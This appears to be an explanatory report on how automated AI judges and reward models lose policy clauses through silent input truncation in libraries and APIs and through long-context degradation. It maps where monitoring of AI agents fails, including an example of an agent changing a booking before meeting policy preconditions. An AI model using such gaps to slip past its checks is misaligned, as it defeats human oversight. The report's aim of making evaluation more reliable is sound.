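# Context truncation and long-context degradation in AI judges, reward models and policy classifiers

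## How automated judges use written rules

AI developers use language models, called judges, to check the behaviour of other AI systems against written rules. A judge receives the rules and some material, such as a chatbot's reply or the log of an agent's actions, and returns a score, a preference between two candidates, or a pass-or-fail verdict. The rules together are called a specification, which can be a constitution (a company's long statement of how its model should behave), a content policy or a short rubric. Each rule that can be checked separately is called a clause. Developers use judges in training, moderation and evaluation, largely because there is far more text than people could read.

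A clause in the rules matters only if its text reaches the judge and affects the verdict. Long rules or long material to judge can interfere with both steps. The software around the judge may remove part of the text before the call without reporting an error, which is called silent truncation. Even when all the text arrives, the judge may perform worse because there is so much of it, which is called long-context degradation. Neither problem is visible in the score the judge returns.

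### Tokens and the judge's prompt

A language model takes in text as tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, defines them as units "such as a word or piece of a word". *Judge AI* (2026), a case study of language models as judges, gives the example of "Good Morning, Jessica!", which may be five tokens: three words, a comma and an exclamation mark. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one call, so the prompt and the answer share this limit.

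When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows that allowance, OpenAI truncates it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and warns that the user may not know which parts remain in the model's context. The operator of a judge can also be unaware of which parts of a conversation remain in the judge's context.

A judge's call has four parts, and the prompt in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) has a typical layout. Instructions set the task, which is to decide whether a response complies. The specification follows, in this case the entire Model Spec. Then comes the material to be judged: one user question and one response. The last part is room for the answer, in which the judge first writes out its reasoning and then decides between "compliant", "non-compliant" and "ambiguous". All four have to fit:

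instructions + specification + material + room for the answer ≤ context window

Suppose a judge has a window of 40,000 tokens, and the specification takes up 35,000, the instructions 500 and the answer 1,500. That leaves 3,000 tokens, or a few pages, for the material being judged, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens is 5,000 too long. The call can fail with an error, which is at least visible. Otherwise, software has to shorten the conversation, the specification or the space for the answer.

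### Training, moderation and checking agents

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model using preferences or scores from another model instead of a person. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026), an explainer from a training organisation for data professionals, describes the central step. The model in training writes two responses to the same prompt, and a separate model picks the one that better follows the constitution. Developers can then train a reward model on many such choices and use its scores as the training signal.

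*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) includes a short prompt for this kind of comparison. The judge gets the constitution, the user's query and two responses, reasons briefly about each response, and ends with A, B or a tie. It must not favour a response for being longer or more fluent unless the constitution requires that. The paper uses the prompt for evaluation, but a training judge could use the same format. Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened, and the constitution has a clause about admitting uncertainty. Response A states a year without qualification. Response B gives the same year and correctly adds that the records conflict. B follows the clause better, so the judge should choose it, and over thousands of similar choices the trained model learns to admit doubt. If the clause has no effect on the judge, A may win because it is shorter.

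In moderation, the judge is a policy classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or violating under a stated policy. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system with one policy document for each category of harm. The model rereads the whole document for every conversation, and the harassment document is over 300 lines long. According to the paper, every rule is there because some boundary case would be unresolved without it. For example, a user might paste in an abusive message they received and ask how to report it. If a clause permits quoting abuse in order to report it, the right label is "allowed". A classifier that didn't apply the clause could easily raise a false alarm by labelling the conversation a violation.

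Judges also check agents, which are models that act through tools such as databases and booking systems. The judge compares a record of the agent's messages and actions with a policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives some of the rules for customer-service agents. Under one rule, the judge should flag an agent that opens a customer's account on a name alone. Under another, the judge should flag a cancellation or deletion only if the agent carried it out and the customer had neither requested nor confirmed it. The judge should not flag an agent for refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids. If the judge passes a record in which the agent opened an account for a caller who gave only a name, that is a false pass, a verdict of compliant on behaviour that violates the specification.

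### Missing text, neglected text and poor judgment

A judge can reach a wrong verdict for three reasons. The relevant clause, or the evidence it applies to, may be missing from the prompt, it may be present but have no effect, or the judge may consider it but apply it badly. Each problem needs a different fix. A larger context window won't help a judge that misunderstands the rule, and even a better judge can't apply a rule it never received.

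An automated judge can make mistakes when its input lacks the evidence or the rule it needs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a case from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which an agent proposed a legitimate change to a retail order. The model checking the proposal saw only a digest of the conversation, and it rejected the change because an 800-character cutoff had removed the order's status. In a case from *Veritas* (2026), the experimenters deliberately withheld the rule. A coding agent had to write a checker without seeing an airline's policy, which gave silver members one free checked bag per basic-economy passenger. The agent looked at stored bookings and concluded that the fare never included a bag, so its checker rejected a run that had correctly booked one. Both errors were false alarms, but a missing prohibition would tend to produce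 false passes.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can neglect text in its prompt, although the task was to find contradictions in the Model Spec rather than to judge behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the whole specification in a single prompt. Over five attempts it reported 16 contradictions, none of which survived manual review. A common mistake was to report two passages as conflicting and miss a nearby exception that resolved the conflict.

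The same model did better when it was given groups of 5 to 26 related rules and had to justify each report. It made 13 reports, of which 5 were valid. The shorter text doesn't explain all of the improvement, because with the same small groups but no required justification, the model made 221 reports, of which 3 were valid. Such a report also doesn't show whether the model overlooked the exception or read it and misunderstood it.

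Poor judgment is easiest to see when the judge's prompt is short. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a set of measures for how well a model complies with a given rulebook, gave the judge one rule at a time. Rhodes and Singer then sent identical prompts and responses to judges from three companies. A single tested model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge. The two substitute judges agreed with the main one on about 84% of verdicts for responses from Claude models and 64% for responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rhodes and Singer attribute the gap to borderline responses, which weaker models produce more often. They truncated responses to a fixed length, so some evidence may have been missing, but all three judges saw the same text. Because each prompt contained only one rule, most of the disagreement was probably about how to apply the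 rule, not the result of a judge overlooking it.

An ordinary score does not show which of these happened, because a verdict of "compliant" does not record what text the judge received or used. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* describes a case where an agent changed a booking before it had met the policy's preconditions. A separate check at the moment of the change caught the violation, but the judge missed it, and any of the three causes could explain the miss.

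A judge's written rationale gives some evidence of whether the judge received a particular clause. If the rationale quotes the clause exactly, that is good evidence that the clause was in the prompt. If it never mentions the clause, the judge could have not received it, overlooked it, or considered it irrelevant. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a related problem in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. OpenAI's own grader gives a rationale and a score from 1 to 7. When they tested their rubrics on responses that people had already labelled, someone had to review each disagreement between verdict and label by hand to find out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.

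Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores for each response, which is a sensible way to reduce chance variation. Repeating the call doesn't help if software has removed a clause from the prompt, because all five calls lack it.

Averaging more verdicts reduces the effect of random error, which affects different clauses from one verdict to the next, but not the effect of bias, which affects the same clauses every time, as when software always removes the end of the specification.

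Suppose a judge checks 1,000 agent records, 20 of which break the rule about opening accounts on a name alone. If it misses all 20 and gets everything else right, its accuracy is 98%, but its clause recall, the share of real violations of that rule that it reports, is zero. Checking another 1,000 records would not change the recall.

Rhodes and Singer found this kind of bias in their own method. When extracting individual rules from a long document, it tended to keep an obligation but drop its exceptions. For example, one extracted rule about handling instructions from other agents omitted the statement that the agent does not have to follow them. A model that correctly relied on this exception would be counted as a violator, so the error could only raise the measured violation rate.

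### How long specifications are

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) in January 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) for Claude Opus 4.5. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) puts it at 30,000 words and reports that researchers had broken it down into 205 rules.

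The Model Spec is probably longer than the constitution. Its October 2025 version has about 240,000 characters, against about 195,000 for the constitution. If the ratios of words and tokens to characters are similar in both documents, that version has roughly 37,000 words and at least 43,000 tokens. This estimate doesn't cover later changes. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another update on August 18, 2026, which added a section on capabilities and limits and removed some outdated guidance. Xie and colleagues counted 405 rules in the August version, 279 of them at markers OpenAI had placed in the text and 126 at markers they added themselves.

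The number of clauses in a document depends on who splits it. Guo and Wolfe tested 225 clauses of the Model Spec, leaving out those about images and agents. Rhodes and Singer extracted 572 candidate rules from the two companies' documents together and, after screening, kept the 68% that an AI system could follow or break in a single response or tool call. On any of these counts, a judge applying a whole document would have to consider hundreds of rules.

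A context window of 200,000 tokens would hold either document and leave plenty of room for the material being judged, while one of 32,000 would hold neither. Window size matters only if the judge receives the full text, and the companies have said little about when their judges do. OpenAI has described one evaluation where the grader does. Guo and Wolfe write that the grader's instructions include the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for the case at hand. They say the Spec should be enough in theory, but the rubric made the grading more accurate in practice.

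It is less clear how much of the written rules a judge sees during training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, but also "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves out the details of training. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude, but this does not establish that a judge receives all of it. *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which an investigator model gets a briefing on 40 areas of the constitution and builds scenarios around them.

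Outside researchers often shorten the rules on purpose. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) replaces the September 2025 Model Spec with a numbered list of one-line rules such as "Be warm" and "No topic is off limits". The list leaves plenty of room in the prompt, but it also leaves the judge without the full document's explanations, examples and exceptions.

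## How software cuts a judge's input

Software can shorten a judge's input automatically, and the developer may never learn that it did. The cut can happen in the code that assembles the prompt, in the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens), while training data is being prepared, or on the server that runs the model. Depending on the program and its settings, text that is too long produces an error, a warning in a log, or no notice.

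### One prompt cut three ways

Suppose a judge has a context window of 16,384 tokens. The instructions take up 384 and the developer reserves 2,000 for the answer, which leaves 14,000 for everything else. The input is a policy of 60 clauses, each 200 tokens long, followed by a 5,000-token transcript of an agent's work. Together they take up 17,000 tokens, 3,000 more than the space available.

If the software keeps the start of this text, the judge gets every clause but loses the last 3,000 tokens of the transcript, so it can't catch a forbidden refund that the agent issued near the end. If the software keeps the end, the judge gets the whole transcript but loses clauses 1 to 15. If the software cuts the middle, it keeps 7,000 tokens on each side and the judge loses clauses 36 to 50. The judge returns a verdict in all three cases. Losing a prohibition tends to cause false passes and losing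 an exception tends to cause false alarms, so the direction of the error depends on where each clause happens to be in the policy.

When software keeps the end of the input, longer transcripts push out more of the policy. A 2,000-token transcript fits alongside all 60 clauses. Each further 200 tokens removes one clause from the front of the policy, so the judge has lost clauses 1 to 5 at 3,000 tokens and clauses 1 to 30 at 8,000. The judge therefore applies a shorter policy to longer transcripts, though the developer may believe that one policy covers every case.

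These figures assume that the software protects the instructions. If it drops the first 3,000 tokens of the whole prompt instead, the judge loses the instructions, clauses 1 to 13 and the first 16 tokens of clause 14, which could include the words "do not". Losing the instructions is easier to notice than losing clauses alone, because without them the judge may not give a verdict in the expected form.

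### Application code and tokenizers

Developers sometimes cap each message at a fixed number of characters so that one very long message can't crowd out the rest. In the tau2-bench case, an 800-character cap removed the order's status. The cap can be a single line of code that keeps the first part of a string. This is an ordinary operation, so it produces no error or warning unless the developer writes one. The cap applies even when the context window has room to spare. It can also hide the loss from later checks, because if a cap reduces the transcript in the example to 2,000 tokens, the prompt fits and later programs find no problem to report.

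Libraries that connect an application to a model can have their own limits. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a setting that by default removes the leftmost tokens of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens. Under that default, the judge in the example would get the last 2,048 tokens of the transcript and none of the policy.

The tokenizer can also enforce a maximum length. In Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, truncation is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, so the tokenizer passes on the full text even if it is longer than the model can accept. If a developer turns truncation on without choosing a length, the tokenizer cuts the text to the limit stored with the model. Some models have no stored limit, and for those the tokenizer cuts nothing.

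Developers can give the tokenizer two texts as a pair, such as a policy and a transcript. The standard truncation setting then removes tokens one at a time from whichever text is longer. In the example, the policy has 12,000 tokens and the transcript has 5,000. The policy is still longer after losing 3,000 tokens, so the whole cut comes from the policy. If the tokenizer cuts from the right, the judge loses clauses 46 to 60, the last quarter of the policy. Other settings cut only the first text or only the second.

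The tokenizer returns a count of the removed tokens only if the developer asks for one. Hugging Face notes that asking for the removed tokens causes an error when the input is a pair of texts under the standard setting.

Truncation can also spoil a reward model's score without removing any rule. Reward models built with the Transformers library commonly produce their score at a special token that marks the end of the text. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post by the team behind that reward-model benchmark, describes a failure involving this token. With truncation on, the tokenizer cut text from the right and did not add the end marker, although the team had set it to do so. In a printed batch of five inputs, two lacked the marker, so the library could not determine where to read the score. The team turned truncation off and changed the side on which the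 tokenizer pads short texts. Scores then varied less between runs, though the post doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Training data

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models on preferences and rewards, handles long examples differently depending on the kind of training. For reward models, the default limit is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, including the user's prompt where the dataset supplies one. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* explains that TRL drops a preference pair entirely if either the preferred or the rejected version exceeds the limit. A reward model trained with this default therefore learns nothing from long conversations or from any example that contains the full Model Spec or Claude's constitution.

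Other kinds of training in TRL shorten long examples instead, mainly to save memory. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, TRL applies a single DPO length limit to the prompt and response combined. TRL no longer offers separate limits for each, and the documentation advises developers to filter or shorten long examples beforehand.

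Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens, the prompt takes up 900, and TRL cuts off the end of the text. Only the first 124 tokens of each response remain. If the two responses differ only after that point, the model trains on two identical texts, one labelled better and the other worse.

For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, TRL can also pack several examples together to fill the available length. By default, it discards any part of an example that exceeds the limit. Another setting splits the long example into pieces and keeps them all.

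A limit can also apply when the developer has set none. A 2025 version of Hugging Face's TRL library included a component for preparing chat data that cut each example at 1,024 tokens, or at the model's own limit if that was lower. The component's code contained no warning about the cut.

### Model APIs

OpenAI's Responses API rejects over-long input by default. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists a `truncation` setting that defaults to `disabled`, which makes such requests fail with a 400 (bad request) error.

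The cause of such an error isn't always obvious. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer kept getting this error even though the system prompt and user messages were short. The requests also used earlier conversation history and a file search, and the developer suspected that one of these had filled the context window.

When the developer sets `truncation` to `auto`, the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. If the policy is a separate message at the start, the API could drop all 60 clauses at once. The same setting used to drop items from the middle, according to OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, from an earlier version of its Java library. A developer who put the policy first to protect it under the old behaviour would now have it where the API starts dropping items.

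Users have also found that `auto` cuts text that should have fit. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a forum thread from March 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, which one participant said accepts up to 272,000 tokens of input. The API cut a single message from 136,958 tokens to 72,002. One user then split a text of about the same length into several messages. When one message had 77,951 tokens, the total fell by 5,949, exactly enough to bring that message down to 72,002. When no message was longer than 68,208 tokens, the API cut nothing.

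The tests suggest a limit of about 72,000 tokens per message. OpenAI's description of the setting doesn't mention this limit, and OpenAI may have changed it since. The API returned no error, and the users noticed only because it counted fewer input tokens than they had sent. A judge's prompt with the Model Spec and a long agent log in one message could easily reach this limit.

The API gives more information about answers that stop early than about shortened inputs. Its responses have a field for the reason an answer is incomplete, and the values OpenAI lists for it include the output-token limit but not a shortened input.

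Cohere, another company that sells access to language models, has an automatic truncation setting. *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that the API splits attached documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance, and drops the least relevant until the prompt fits. The API never drops the last few messages of the conversation, and returns error 400 if those alone are too long. For a judge whose policy is an attached document, this is probably better than a cut at a fixed place, but the judge then depends on the ranking. A clause about confirming a customer's identity might rank low for a transcript in which nobody mentions identity, even though that transcript violates the clause.

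### Local servers

Developers who run open models on their own machines often use a server program such as vLLM, which can trim prompts through a setting called `truncate_prompt_tokens`. An older edition of vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server* documentation lists no default value for it. According to a reply in *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, a thread on the project's forum, the setting keeps the last tokens of a prompt and drops the start. In another thread, *How to to set sample params default for all requests*, a developer asks how to make vLLM shorten every over-long request instead of failing, and is told that each request has to include the setting. Both replies appear to be automated, but they are consistent with the documentation.

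The prompt and the answer share vLLM's window, so a long prompt can also cut off the answer. Suppose the transcript in the example has 3,500 tokens and nobody has reserved room for the answer. The prompt fits but leaves only 500 tokens, and a judge that reasons before deciding may run out before it reaches a verdict. According to a reply in *Output truncated without reason*, vLLM marks such an answer with the finish reason "length", so software that reads the verdicts can detect the problem by checking this field.

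The server in llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, also rejects prompts that are too long. Before the fix described in llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length*, it could return an HTTP success code with the error message inside the response when streaming. An application that checked only the code would have treated the failed request as successful.

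Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, is the most likely of these to shorten a prompt without the developer noticing. Its default window depends on the graphics card's memory. Ollama's *Context length* page lists about 4,000 tokens for cards with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for cards with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. A judge with the same code and model could therefore receive a whole policy on one machine and only part of it on another. Ollama's documentation is inconsistent about the default, since another help page gives a flat 4,096 tokens and an older copy of the *FAQ* gives 2,048.

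When a prompt exceeds the context window, Ollama drops the oldest messages first, keeps system messages where it can, and runs the model on the rest without an error, according to *Silent Truncation*, part of a FAUN.dev course on running models locally. Ollama records the cut only in its detailed debugging log, which is normally off, according to the course.

At least some cuts produce an ordinary warning. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user of the document-search application RAGFlow reports one from October 2025. The user had set the application to 8,192 tokens, but Ollama was still running with its default of 4,096. Ollama cut 243 tokens from a prompt of 4,339, and the user says the missing text included part of the instructions. The course and the user's log refer to different parts of Ollama's code, which may explain why one cut produced a warning and the other only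 a debugging entry. Both notices are in the server's log, so a judging application that reads only the model's answers would miss them.

Developers can set two options on each request to Ollama. One shortens the chat history when the prompt is too long, and the other shifts it when the context window fills up, "instead of erroring". Ollama doesn't state in its programming reference what happens when a developer sets neither.

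The table shows how each setting affects the example prompt of 17,384 tokens for a model with the 16,384-token window. The prompt's instructions, policy and transcript are separate messages, in that order.

| Server and setting | What happens to the prompt | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, default | Rejected | Error 400 |
| OpenAI Responses API, `auto` | Can lose the whole policy | A verdict and a lower token count |
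| vLLM, default | Rejected | An error |
| vLLM, trimmed to 14,384 tokens | Loses the instructions, clauses 1 to 13 and part of clause 14 | An answer, perhaps without a clear verdict |
| Ollama, default on a small graphics card | Loses the whole policy and part of the transcript | A verdict, with any notice only in the server's log |

### Summaries in place of the record

Software can also replace a long record with a shorter version before the judge reads it. The Responses API can compact a conversation automatically once it reaches a token count the developer sets. Developers can also request compaction directly, as OpenAI's *Compact a response* describes. Compaction is meant to let long conversations continue, but a developer might then give the judge the compacted conversation instead of the original log.

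Replacing a transcript with a summary causes no software error, because the shorter text fits the window. A summary can also be harder to notice than a cut, because it reads as complete, while a transcript that stops mid-sentence gives the judge, or a person checking its work, some sign that text is missing. Suppose a policy requires an agent to get the customer's confirmation before cancelling a booking. A summary might state that the agent cancelled the booking and the customer confirmed. Both facts are true, but the judge can't apply the rule without knowing which happened first.

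### Rejecting or trimming long input

Rejection is usually the safer default, since the developer learns from the error that the judge has not read the case. But errors also interrupt work, and trimming is an easy way to stop them. For example, the GitHub user vadimkantorov proposed a change to a model-training framework in which vLLM was raising errors on over-long prompts. The change makes vLLM shorten those prompts silently, so training continues and the developer gets no error showing that they were cut.

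Rejection can still bias the results if the developer leaves the rejected cases out of the average. Longer agent transcripts contain more actions, so they probably contain more violations. Suppose a judge has to check 1,000 transcripts, and 900 fit but 100 are too long. 45 of the short transcripts and 30 of the long ones contain violations, so the true rate is 7.5%. Assume the judge is always right when it has the full text. If the server rejects the long transcripts and the developer averages the rest, the reported rate is 5%.

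If the server trims the long transcripts instead, and the judge still finds half of their violations, the reported rate is 6%. That is closer to the truth, but the developer can't tell how far off it is. With rejection, the developer knows that 100 cases have no verdict, so the total is between 45 and 145 violations, and the true rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%. The developer can narrow that range by having people read some of the rejected transcripts or by running them through a judge with a larger window. After silent trimming, the developer doesn't know which verdicts to check again.

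Dropping long cases can also bias training. By default, TRL removes every reward-model training pair in which either version is too long, so if detailed answers tend to be long, the reward model trains on few of them. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that reinforcement learning methods that ignore outputs over a length limit introduce a systematic bias, whose effect depends on the dataset and the current length of the model's outputs. The post is about the outputs of the model being trained, not the inputs of a judge, so it supports the point about reward models only by analogy.

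## How position and length affect what a model uses

A model can use text poorly even when it receives every token. Researchers distinguish position effects, where performance changes with the location of the needed text in the input, from length effects, where performance changes with the amount of input while the needed text stays the same. Moving the rules to another part of the prompt may help a judge with a position effect, but to address a length effect, the developer has to shorten the prompt or choose a different model.

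Most of the experiments test models on finding facts, arithmetic or short coding problems. Judging behaviour against a long policy is a different task, so these results show what kinds of error to look for in a judge, but not how often a judge makes them.

### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on position. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. The model received the question, the passage with the answer, and 9, 19 or 29 other passages of up to 100 tokens each. A search system picked the other passages for their relevance to the question, but none contained the answer. The researchers varied the answer passage's position in the list.

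Accuracy was highest when the answer came at the start or the end and lowest when it came in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could drop by more than 20% depending on the answer's position. The model scored 88.3% when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory. The prompt told the model to use only the passages provided, which may have kept it from using what it already knew.

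A larger context window did not help. OpenAI offered the same model with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the two versions had nearly identical curves on inputs that fit both.

The second task tested little except retrieval. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, even though finding an exact match and copying its partner takes no judgment.

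Liu and colleagues also tried putting the question both before and after the data. Models then retrieved the pairs almost perfectly, but the pattern in question answering barely changed, so repeating the question may not help with harder tasks.

"Lost in the Middle" proposes that anyone who says a model uses long input reliably should show that its performance differs little between the best and worst positions for the relevant information. An average can hide this difference. Suppose a policy has 60 clauses, and a judge reports 95% of violations of the first 20 and the last 20 but only 65% of violations of the middle 20. If violations are spread evenly across the clauses, the judge's overall recall is 85%, which doesn't reveal the lower recall on the middle third.

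### When the input nearly fills the window

Later studies did not always find the U-shaped pattern. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) noted that the studies reporting it had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a study using about 100,000 tokens did not find it. They suspected that the pattern depended on how much of the context window the input filled. An input of 16,000 tokens fills half of a 32,000-token window but an eighth of a 128,000-token one.

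The researchers tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In a typical item, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. They put these facts at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total input length from 6% to 100% of the context window. Each item had a retrieval question about a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?) and a reasoning question that required combining facts (is Samantha younger than Julian?).

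To measure the loss in the middle, they added the advantage of the first position over the middle to the advantage of the last position over the middle:

loss in the middle = (first − middle) + (last − middle)

If accuracy at either the start or the end is no higher than in the middle, the measure is set to zero because the curve is no longer U-shaped. For example, if accuracy were 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end, the measure would be 20 + 15 = 35 points. If accuracy at the start then fell to 68% and the others stayed the same, the measure would be zero, even though the model had become worse overall.

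In the experiment, the loss of accuracy on text in the middle was greatest when inputs filled up to half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy on early text fell to the level of the middle or below it, while late text kept most of its advantage. Accuracy then no longer followed a U shape, but rose the closer the text was to the end.

This matters when a judge's prompt starts with the policy and ends with the transcript. With a short transcript, the beginning of the policy is in a favourable position. As transcripts get longer and the prompt approaches the window limit, the same clauses may lose their influence even though the software hasn't removed any of them. The effect would resemble the cut from the front in the 60-clause example, but you couldn't detect it by counting tokens. The size of the effect may not be the same for rules as for facts about Julie and Samantha.

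Veseli and colleagues also tested whether the position of facts in the text affects a model's ability to find them or to reason about them. Most of the position effect on reasoning disappeared when they counted only the cases where the model had answered the retrieval question correctly. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds the facts.

### Length when the text is easy to find

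In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find the relevant text still does worse on long inputs than on short ones. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two. The evidence was in one block at the very start, where a model should find it most easily.

The experiments used four kinds of problem. In one, the model read the values of 50 variables and added up three of them. The other three came from standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The main experiments tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct, with essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler.

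In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to recite the evidence and question, counting a single wrong token as failure. Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly from 30,000-token inputs, the same number as from short ones, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 points. The gap was wider on the task of adding variables. With about 7,000 tokens of input, Llama's accuracy had already fallen 59 points from a starting level of 96%, while its recitation score had dropped by only 8 points. Mistral's accuracy fell 44 points from a starting level of 68%, and its recitation score fell 2 points.

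Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on adding variables and Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K. The smallest loss for either model on any task was about 7 points. The researchers then put the evidence after the spaces, right next to the question, to keep the distance between the two constant. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

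The strictest test masked the filler so that the model could take in no information from it. The evidence and the question were the same as in the short version, only further apart. The table gives accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
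| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Some of the loss in the masked test may come from the unusual input, since ordinary text never has an empty gap of 30,000 positions. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 19.4 with spaces. If distraction were the problem, spaces should have caused the larger loss.

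Larger commercial models did better. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 up to 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini added variables without mistakes at every length. At the greatest length, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

The Claude results are harder to interpret. Claude's MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Refusals or misformatted answers probably explain part of that. The paper also prints identical figures for Claude on adding variables and on HumanEval, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.

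Du and colleagues report in their summary that performance dropped by 13.9% to 85% across all five models, but GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points in the published test with spaces. They also did not check recitation in the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite from long inputs. The evidence that length does harm even when a model can find the text perfectly therefore comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These models are far behind the best current ones, but a developer who needs a cheap judge might well choose one of similar size.

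### Reciting the evidence first

The same paper tests a simple remedy that takes two calls. In the first, the model copies out the relevant parts of the long input. The second starts a new context with only those parts and the question. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K problems padded with essays.

| Tokens of filler | Answering directly | Reciting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
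| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting helped by 5.6 points even with no filler, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on length. But the benefit grew to 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens, and most of that probably comes from the shorter second prompt.

The gains were smaller for GPT-4o, which Du and colleagues tested on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. On the harder task, reciting raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier one, the model scored 88.2% at 128,000 tokens with or without reciting.

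The remedy depends on the first call retrieving the right passages. When the small open models failed to do this in RULER, reciting gave worse results than answering directly. If a judge leaves a clause out of its recitation, that clause will be missing from the second prompt.

### Indirect wording and similar passages

In the experiments so far, the question usually made clear which text the model needed. Policies often make this less clear, since a rule about confirming a customer's identity may share almost no words with a transcript that violates it.

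Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on questions whose wording resembled the answer to different degrees. Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages so developers can keep prompts short, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. It published its code, which lets others check the results.

The researchers hid a sentence in a longer text and asked a question that the sentence answered. For each question, they wrote eight versions of the sentence, some close to the question in meaning and others more remote, and tested each version at eight input lengths and eleven positions. In short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the remote versions. As the researchers added irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster for the remote versions than for the close ones. The question and answer stayed the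 same, so the added text must have caused the fall.

They found no notable effect of position in this test, whereas Liu and colleagues had found one two years earlier. The models were newer, and finding one sentence may be too easy a task to reveal the effect. If a judge passes such a test at every position, its developer has learned little about how it handles rules that interact.

Passages that resembled the correct answer also lowered accuracy. In one test, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The researchers added sentences with advice from a professor, the worst advice from the classmate, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice that the narrator no longer thought was the best. Even one of these distractors lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it more. The effect grew as the input got longer.

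Policies contain many such near-matches because neighbouring clauses often cover the same subject under different conditions. For example, a refund rule for cancelled flights can look like the right rule for a delayed flight. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. If a judge's output expresses uncertainty, the developer at least has a case to check.

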